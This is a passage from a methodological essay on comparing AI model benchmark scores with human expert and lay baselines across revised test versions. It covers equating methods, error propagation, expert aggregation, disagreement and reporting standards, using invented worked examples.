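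$$C = \frac{M - L}{E - L}$$

C = (M − L)/(E − L), where M is the model's score, L is the lay average and E is the expert average. A model at the lay average gets 0 and one at the expert average gets 1. In the invented example, the model scored 74 on version B, which linear conversion turns into 85 on version A. The lay group averaged 70 on version A and the experts averaged 82, so C is 15/12, or 1.25. On version B, the lay group averaged 62 and the experts' converted average is 71.6, so C is 12/9.6, which is also 1.25.

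This is not a coincidence. If a score x on B corresponds to a + bx on A, then

$$C_A = \frac{(a+bM)-(a+bL)}{(a+bE)-(a+bL)} = \frac{b(M-L)}{b(E-L)} = C_B$$

If all three groups took the same version, an analyst can calculate C without equating the scores. A linear conversion of those scores to another version would not change C, because the constant a cancels in the differences and the slope b cancels in the ratio.

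Equating matters when the baseline comes from another version, as it does here, because C then depends on the method. It also matters when the conversion is curved, because C then differs between versions.

| Method | C with the model's score converted to A | C with the experts' score converted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean conversion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear conversion | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Equipercentile conversion | 1.15 | 1.19 |
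| Regression | 0.88 | 1.79 |

All of these conversions are estimated from people's scores. If the linear conversion is instead estimated from the invented panel of AI models, the model's 74 becomes 78 on A, and C falls to 0.67.

### The error in the index

C combines three uncertain numbers. To find its standard error, an analyst works out how much C changes when each of them changes slightly. Raising M by one point raises C by 1/(E − L). Raising E by one point lowers C by about C/(E − L), and raising L by one point changes it by (C − 1)/(E − L). If the three errors are independent, their squared contributions add up:

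$$SE_C = \frac{\sqrt{SE_M^2 + (C-1)^2\,SE_L^2 + C^2\,SE_E^2}}{E-L}$$

Suppose the standard errors are 3 points for the model's converted score, 1 for the lay average and 4 for the expert average. The terms under the square root are 9, 0.06 and 25, so the standard error of C is 5.84/12, or about 0.49.

Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the experts. If four experts' scores had a standard deviation of 8, their mean would have a standard error of 4. Using 16 such experts would reduce that to 2 and the standard error of C to 0.33. Testing more lay people would make almost no difference.

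Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 0.30 to 2.20. This is only approximate because the gap between experts and lay people is itself uncertain, and dividing by a small gap can give a very large C. Fieller's method, which is designed for ratios, gives 0.61 to 3.86. Both intervals are compatible with a model somewhat below the experts or far above them.

The index breaks down when experts and lay people score alike. If the experts had averaged 72 instead of 82, C would be 7.5, although the model's answers would be the same. If they had averaged 69, C would be −15, which would look terrible even though the model beat both groups. A small gap is plausible on moral tests, since the philosophers in the experiments by Kilov and colleagues did no better than lay people. *Notes on MoReBench*, a summary of the benchmark, also reports that the benchmark's criteria don't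 separate medium-quality from high-quality reasoning well.

In that case, it is better to report the differences in points. In the original example, the model is 15 points above the lay average, with a standard error of 3.2, and 3 points above the experts, with a standard error of 5. The model clearly beat the lay group, but we can't tell whether it is better or worse than the experts. These differences would remain usable even if the experts and lay people had the same average.

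### Average, majority or best expert

An expert baseline also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' scores. The average describes a typical member of the group. Some studies set a higher standard by using the best of several attempts. For normally distributed scores, the expected best of two is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of three is 0.85.

If expert scores have a standard deviation of 8, the best of two experts would score about 86.5 on version A and the best of three about 88.8. The model's converted score of 85 would then give a C of 0.91 against the best of two or 0.80 against the best of three, instead of 1.25. Because the model would be above the average expert but below the best of two, a headline could say either that it had reached "expert level" or that it had not.

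The bias is larger if the analyst picks the best expert answer to each dilemma than if they pick the best expert overall. Suppose three experts are equally good overall, but each one's scores on single dilemmas vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking the best answer each time gives a baseline about 17 points above their average, however many dilemmas there are. Picking the expert with the best average over 25 dilemmas would add only about 3.4 points. No single expert could be expected to match the first baseline, because it combines the best answers from all three.

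Outside ethics, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. Experts and models had the same computing budget, and the same AI coding agent ran their experiments.

One of the paper's two measures has the same form as C:

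$$s = \frac{y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

The zero point here is a deliberately weak solution, not the average of a lay group, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean halfway between lay people and experts. A small denominator is less likely with this zero point, because the tasks were designed so that an expert could do far better than the weak solution.

The other measure compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.30 times the efficiency of the expert baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model's six attempts per task but kept only the best attempt for people. This favors the experts, so the finding that Opus 5.5 beat them is stronger than it looks. A model that scored just below the baseline could still be better than a typical expert.

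The interval reflects variation between tasks and between runs. The paper doesn't describe resampling the experts, so the interval probably leaves out the uncertainty from having only two or three experts per task. A fairer design would compare the average human score with the average model score, or the best of three human attempts with the best of three model runs.

For questions with fixed answers, another option is the experts' majority vote. If three experts each answer 80% of the questions correctly and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, almost ten points better than a typical expert. The gain is smaller if the experts share the same blind spots. On questions that each expert has only a 40% chance of getting right, the vote is less accurate than a single expert, with the majority right just 35% of the time.

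### When experts disagree

On many moral questions, the answer key is the experts' majority opinion. This gives each expert an unfair advantage, because their own vote helped decide the key. Suppose three experts each have an 80% chance of giving the more popular answer. Each expert will agree with the panel's majority 84% of the time, but a model with the same 80% chance and no vote will agree with it only 74% of the time. To remove this ten-point advantage, an analyst should score each expert against a key made from the other experts' answers.

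Disagreement between experts also limits how well anyone can score. Two experts checked the AI judge of *MoReBench* by grading 7,176 pairs of a response and a criterion. The developers treated one expert's grades as correct and used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", to measure agreement with them. The second expert scored 74.9 and the AI judge 77.2.

The paper also gives the experts' agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This doesn't match the macro-F1. When two graders choose "met" about equally often, kappa is about twice the macro-F1 minus one, which here is about 0.50. A kappa of 0.50 would mean the experts disagreed a good deal about whether a response met a criterion.

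The judge agreed with one expert more often than another expert did, but this doesn't mean that the judge is the better grader. Suppose each expert gives the consensus grade 85% of the time and their errors are independent. Two experts would then agree about 75% of the time, while a judge that always gave the consensus grade would agree with either of them 85% of the time. Agreement between experts is therefore a useful reference point, but a judge's agreement with an expert can exceed it.

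If the disagreement reflects different values and not slips, a single key throws away information. Researchers can instead compare the whole distribution of human judgments with the distribution of a model's. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 51,776 judgments by its users, who are not experts. They asked each model for as many judgments as there were human ones and calculated

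$$\Delta = |\,p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{model}}\,|$$

where p is the proportion of judgments that call the behavior acceptable. The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a mixed group of models that took turns answering. On dilemmas where people split almost evenly, it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixed group.

Part of this rise comes from how the gap is measured. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agreed, but 0.45 when 55% did. The GPT models had smaller gaps than that on the most divided dilemmas, though Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on one verdict. Random variation also contributes. Each dilemma had 32 human judgments on average, and with samples of that size, a model that matched an evenly divided public perfectly would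 still show an average gap of about 0.10.

The Reddit users judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten ones, because the originals might have been in their training data. A check with two groups of readers found that the rewrites kept the main facts, but it didn't test whether people would judge the rewrites the same way as the originals.

The same method would work for experts, but it needs more of them than most studies have. With three experts per dilemma, the proportion who approve can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and its standard error is 0.29 if experts overall are evenly divided. Reducing that to 0.10 takes 25 experts per dilemma.

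Bayesian models of annotators (the people who label the items) make better use of small panels. In a common kind, each item has an unknown true label, and each annotator has an unknown probability of reporting it. The model estimates both from the pattern of agreement across many items, and keeps annotators with few answers close to the average. Suppose it estimates that one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first calls an action acceptable and the others call it unacceptable. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that "acceptable" is the true label are

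$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

The probability is therefore 80%, although the majority voted the other way. The result also has a stated uncertainty, which an analyst can carry through to the model's score.

This method is weak because it assumes each dilemma has one true label. If nine consequentialists and one Kantian judge a set of dilemmas, it will rate the Kantian as unreliable, even if the Kantian is consistently applying a different theory. Analysts can avoid this by modeling several groups of experts, each with its own typical answers. That takes more data, and they still have to decide how much each group should count in the baseline.

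### The objection that moral expertise is contested

Some people doubt that moral experts exist. No later test can show that a philosopher was wrong about euthanasia, as one can for a doctor's diagnosis, and philosophers who have studied the question for decades still disagree. Researchers also disagree about whom to include as experts. Five of the 18 ethics experts recruited by Meincke and colleagues were pastors or rabbis, while MoReBench's developers looked for training or experience in moral philosophy. Nearly nine in ten of the MoReBench experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and *MoReBench* proposes similar studies across other cultures.

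The usual reply is that a baseline describes how a specific group scored and doesn't set a standard of truth. A C of 1.25 means that, on this test, the model scored further above these lay people than these experts did. Someone who thinks philosophers have no special moral insight can still accept that statement. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise describe their results as relative to the skill of the experts they recruited.

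I think this reply works for experts who take the test, but not for those who write the criteria. The criteria writers' views set the standard, because a model loses points for leaving out what they consider important.

*MoReBench* tried to limit this by telling reviewers to remove criteria that many moral philosophers would reject. It also includes a separate set of 150 scenarios in which the task is to reason within a given theory, such as Kant's or Bentham's. Expertise is much less contested there, since people who reject utilitarianism can still agree on who applies it correctly. A human baseline would be easier to defend on those scenarios than on the main benchmark, but *MoReBench* reports scores only for models.

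## Reporting converted and calibrated scores

In the invented example, "the model scored 85 and the experts scored 82" would be misleading, because the model never took the version the experts took and its 85 is an estimate. Readers can check that estimate only if the report also gives the raw score, the exact versions, the conversion and a description of the people whose scores the conversion is based on.

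### A filled-in example

Raw and converted scores belong side by side, with a label showing which is which.

| Test-taker (all numbers invented) | Raw score on A | Raw score on B | Score on A's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay group | 70 | 62 | 70 (observed) |
| Experts | 82 | not taken | 82 (observed) |
| Model | not taken | 74 | 85 (converted) |
| Another model | not taken | 70 | 80 (converted) |

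The rest of the report could look like this.

| What a reader needs | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Versions | A is release 1.0 and B is release 2.0, with 50 dilemmas each; prompts, scoring rules and AI judge attached |
| Model | Exact name, date and settings; 10 full runs |
| Conversion | Score on A = 1.25 × score on B − 7.5 |
| Linking sample and design | 200 adults took both versions, half of them starting with A; correlation .7 |
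| Exclusions | 12 of the original 212 people, for leaving dilemmas blank; no model runs |
| Range | 54 to 76 on B, where linear and equipercentile conversion agree to within two points |
| Result with another method | 83.8 (equipercentile) |
| Experts | Four clinical ethicists, who each took A once without a time limit; SD 8 |
| Check on AI models | Ten models took both versions, and a conversion estimated on them gives 78 |
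| Uncertainty | Standard error for each source, listed below |

The conclusion might read: "On version B, the model scored 12 points above the lay average. We can't tell whether it scored above or below the experts, because the conversion estimated on people puts it 3 points above them and the conversion estimated on AI models puts it 4 points below. The 95% interval for the first estimate runs from 7 points below the experts to 13 above."

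The comparison with the lay group needs no conversion because the lay group and the model both took B. A report should lead with any comparisons of this kind.

A reader can use the formula to convert other scores or try a different slope. A curved conversion needs a table with a row for every score. The report should also mention any rescaling of averages, because the rescaling in the 1999 study of the Defining Issues Test (DIT) hid any overall difference in level between the two versions.

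School testing offers a good model for reporting exclusions. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* covers Scotland's part in PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. Scotland excluded 7.89% of eligible pupils, above the 5% guideline and up from 6.57% in 2022. The report breaks down exclusions within schools by reason, and the largest increase came from pupils who had changed schools between sampling and testing. It also compares the pupils who took part with the full eligible sample and finds that those who took part had slightly higher earlier attainment. Readers can use this information to judge how far a change in who took the test might explain a change in the results.

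### How the errors combine

The model's lead over the experts has at least four sources of random error. If they are independent, their squares add up:

$$SE^2_{\text{lead}} = b^2\left(SE^2_{\text{runs}} + SE^2_{\text{items}}\right) + SE^2_{\text{conversion}} + SE^2_{\text{experts}}$$

Here b is the slope of the conversion, 1.25, which turns errors on B's scale into errors on A's scale.

| Source | Invented data | Standard error on A's scale | Share of variance |
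|---|---|---|---|
| Model's runs | 10 runs with an SD of 2.5 on B | 1.0 | 4% |
| Choice of dilemmas | The model's lead over people has an SD of 15 across 50 dilemmas | 2.7 | 28% |
| Conversion | 200 people | 0.9 | 4% |
| Expert average | 4 experts with an SD of 8 | 4.0 | 64% |
| Total | | 5.0 | 100% |

Doubling the linking sample to 400 people would reduce the total only from 5.0 to 4.9, while testing 16 experts instead of four would reduce it to 3.6. Without this breakdown, a developer might spend money on adding people to the linking sample instead of testing more experts.

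The total includes an error term for the choice of dilemmas because the conversion corrects for how hard B's 50 dilemmas are for people, but those dilemmas may still suit this model better or worse than others would. An analyst whose claim covers only the dilemmas in A and B can leave this term out, which reduces the total to 4.2. A claim about moral dilemmas in general needs this term and a second one for the experts, because their average depends on the dilemmas in A.

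NIST illustrates the same choice with 22 language models. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. It is too large for a claim about a fixed set of questions but valid for a claim about similar questions in general. Running each question more times can make the general estimate more precise. A report should therefore specify which claim its interval is for.

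The total also leaves out the gap between the two conversion results, 85 when the conversion is estimated on people and 78 when it is estimated on AI models. That gap comes mainly from the choice between two assumptions rather than from random variation between samples, so reporting both results is clearer than adding another term to the formula.

### Errors that two models share

Scores converted in the same way share the same error. Suppose the conversion is three points too high because people were tired when they took B. Both models' converted scores are then three points too high, and so is each model's lead over the experts, who took A. The difference between the two models is still correct.

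Sampling error in the conversion mostly cancels in the same way. The models scored 74 and 70 on B, which convert to 85 and 80. The five-point difference is the slope times the four-point difference on B, so it is affected only by an error in the slope, not by an error in the overall level. With 200 people, the slope has a standard error of about 0.06, which adds about 0.25 points of error to the difference between the models. An analyst who treated the two conversion errors as independent would get 1.2 points, nearly five times too much.

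Testing more models doesn't reduce an error in the conversion, because all the converted scores share it. If ten models all have converted scores slightly above the expert average, a small correction to the conversion could put all ten below it, so these are not ten separate findings.

PISA has a standard procedure for this problem. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) explains that the survey does not re-estimate old results when its methods change. It adds a "link error" to comparisons with earlier years:

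$$SE_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{SE^2_{2018} + SE^2_{\text{earlier}} + \text{link error}^2}$$

Analysts estimate the link error by putting an earlier survey's results on the 2018 scale and measuring how much the countries' new averages differ from the published ones. For reading, the link error is 7.77 points between 2003 and 2018 and 3.93 points between 2015 and 2018.

Suppose a country's reading average has a standard error of 3 points in each year and rises by 12 points between 2003 and 2018. The standard error of the change is 4.2 points without the link error, which makes the rise look clearly significant, but 8.9 points with it, so the rise could easily be noise. The OECD leaves the link error out for gaps between boys and girls, because a shift in the whole scale moves both groups equally.

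How much the link error matters depends on the size of the other errors. Monseur and Berezner quote a 1988 study by Sheehan and Mislevy in which linking increased the standard errors of score changes by only about 2% for individuals but about 200% for groups, where it made up about 90% of the total error variance. A large group's average has little other error, so most of its error comes from the link. In the invented example, the expert panel is so small that the conversion error hardly matters, but it would matter more with hundreds of experts and thousands of dilemmas.

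### What reporting standards ask for

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed guidance on human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and recommended how to design, carry out and report a baseline. They then turned these recommendations into a checklist, applied it to 115 published baselines, and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

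*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper on several problems with human baselines. Small samples make the baselines noisy. Some reports state that a model is "above human average" without defining the people's level of expertise. Researchers also shorten tests for people to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare with a model's.

*HumanVQA* (2026), a more recent audit, found similar gaps in the reports for 101 benchmarks that test AI models on images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score for it, but only one stated a time limit. Human scores can depend heavily on the time allowed, so without a stated limit nobody can reproduce the conditions or tell whether a later version matches them.

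STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though its developers think much of it applies elsewhere. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. These are the criteria for human baselines.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of participants and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
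| Scores | Summary statistics, such as the average | Uncertainty, the reason for the choice of statistics, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and time actually spent |

The model report itself must include all this, even if someone else collected the baseline and described it elsewhere. A report that copied the experts' score of 82 from an old paper without saying who the experts were would not meet this requirement.

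STREAM also covers some changes of version. For full credit, a report that uses only part of a test must explain how the evaluators chose the items, and a report must disclose and justify any departure from the designers' recommended scoring or testing method. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which turned a multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one in its report on o3.

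Under these rules, a developer would have to disclose that the experts took A and the model took B. But none of the 28 criteria requires the developer to report how many points that difference accounts for, the conversion, or the linking sample. The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers how to produce a baseline, not how to carry an existing one over to a revised benchmark.

Even STREAM's current requirements go beyond common practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three companies' spring 2025 reports with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

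Costa proposes a minimum set of details to report with a forecast of AI progress, including the benchmark's version, the history of its items, the linking function, and the exact model, tools, judge and computing budget. With the linking sample and its exclusions added, that list would cover most of what should be reported with a converted score.

### Releasing the answers to each question

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish the question, testing conditions, responses and scores for each item as well as the total scores. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, so readers can see some version changes that the benchmark's name doesn't show.

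Results for individual items can reveal problems hidden by an average score. One benchmark in the archive tests simple deduction with questions about which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected the models' tendency to answer with certain animals. If a revision changed how often each animal was the correct answer, scores could change without any change in deductive ability.

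One objection is that published items will leak into training data. The paper replies that developers can hold some items back, restrict access to approved researchers or delay publication, and that open records make leaks easier to detect. Another objection is that someone has to convert, check and store the data, although evaluators already have the responses and don't need to run the models again.

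If a new version of a benchmark changes only the scoring rule, stored answers are enough to link its scores to the old ones. If the questions change, the two versions must also have test-takers or items in common, however large the archive of answers is. For example, the paper's analysis covers 66 older models on MMLU and 72 newer ones on MMLU-Pro, and the paper warns that the item difficulties from the two groups are not comparable.

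OpenEval contains only models' responses. The responses behind a human baseline should also be released, with participants' consent and their names removed, because a developer can rerun many models but may never be able to recruit the same experts again.

### What developers did with old human scores

A human score measured on an earlier version of a benchmark may not apply to the current one, as with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The developers then released a version with two answer options.

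*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reran models but did not convert the old human baseline from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) or test people on the new version. Its comparison with human level therefore has no standard error that a reader could check.

Part of the data for a better link already exists. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* publishes the answers of 150 models to all 817 questions on the old multiple-choice version. Anyone could run the new version on the models that are still available. A link based on human answers would need new participants.

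When Zhu and Lazar revised the MoReBench criteria, they rescored only the models' responses, so the experts' essays have scores only under the old criteria. If the developers kept the essays, they could be rescored without anyone having to write new ones.

Of these three revisions, only the DIT's came with scores from the same people on both versions.

### Converting, retesting or starting again

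Converting scores is often not the cheapest way to compare a model with experts. Suppose each version takes an hour, lay participants cost $20 an hour and experts cost $200. Giving both versions to 200 lay people would cost $8,000, compared with $3,200 for giving version B to 16 new experts.

Testing new experts on B, the cheaper option, is also more precise. If their scores have a standard deviation of 6.4, equivalent to 8 on A, the standard error of the model's lead is about 2.8 points on B. That is equivalent to 3.5 points on A, compared with 5.0 for the converted comparison with four experts. Because the experts and the model take the same version, this option also avoids assuming that a conversion estimated on people holds for AI models.

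| Option | New data in the invented case | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Convert | 200 people take both versions | Some precision, and certainty that the conversion fits AI models |
| Retest experts on B | 16 experts take B | The connection to the original experts |
| Run the model on A | The model takes A | Little, unless A's questions have leaked |
| Start a new series | None | Every comparison with earlier scores |

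Retesting is less attractive when there are many old scores, because each group or model adds work, while a single conversion can cover any number of scores. Some test-takers are also no longer available. METR had this problem with some older AI systems, and an expert panel from ten years ago would be at least as hard to reassemble. New experts may be better or worse than the old ones, so we can't infer from their average what the original panel would have scored on B.

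Starting a new series makes the most sense when the revision changes what the benchmark measures. The Center for Assessment's *Re-Envisioning Performance Standards Validation* discusses this choice for American school tests. When a test changes fundamentally, setting new performance standards shows users that it measures something different, so they are less likely to treat old and new results as interchangeable. Smaller changes are harder to classify. Many people would keep the old scale if a developer removed ten items in proportion across all topics, but the case for keeping it is much weaker if the developer removes a whole topic.

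The OECD accepts breaks of this kind in PISA. It compares reading results back to 2000, but mathematics only back to 2003 and science only back to 2006, when each subject first became the survey's main focus. Replacing a moral benchmark's everyday dilemmas with medical ones would be at least as good a reason to start a new series of scores.

A developer who starts a new series can still allow for a later conversion by keeping the old questions, everyone's original answers and a set of open-weight models that anyone can rerun. If some people also take both versions while the old one is still in use, later researchers can estimate the conversion themselves.
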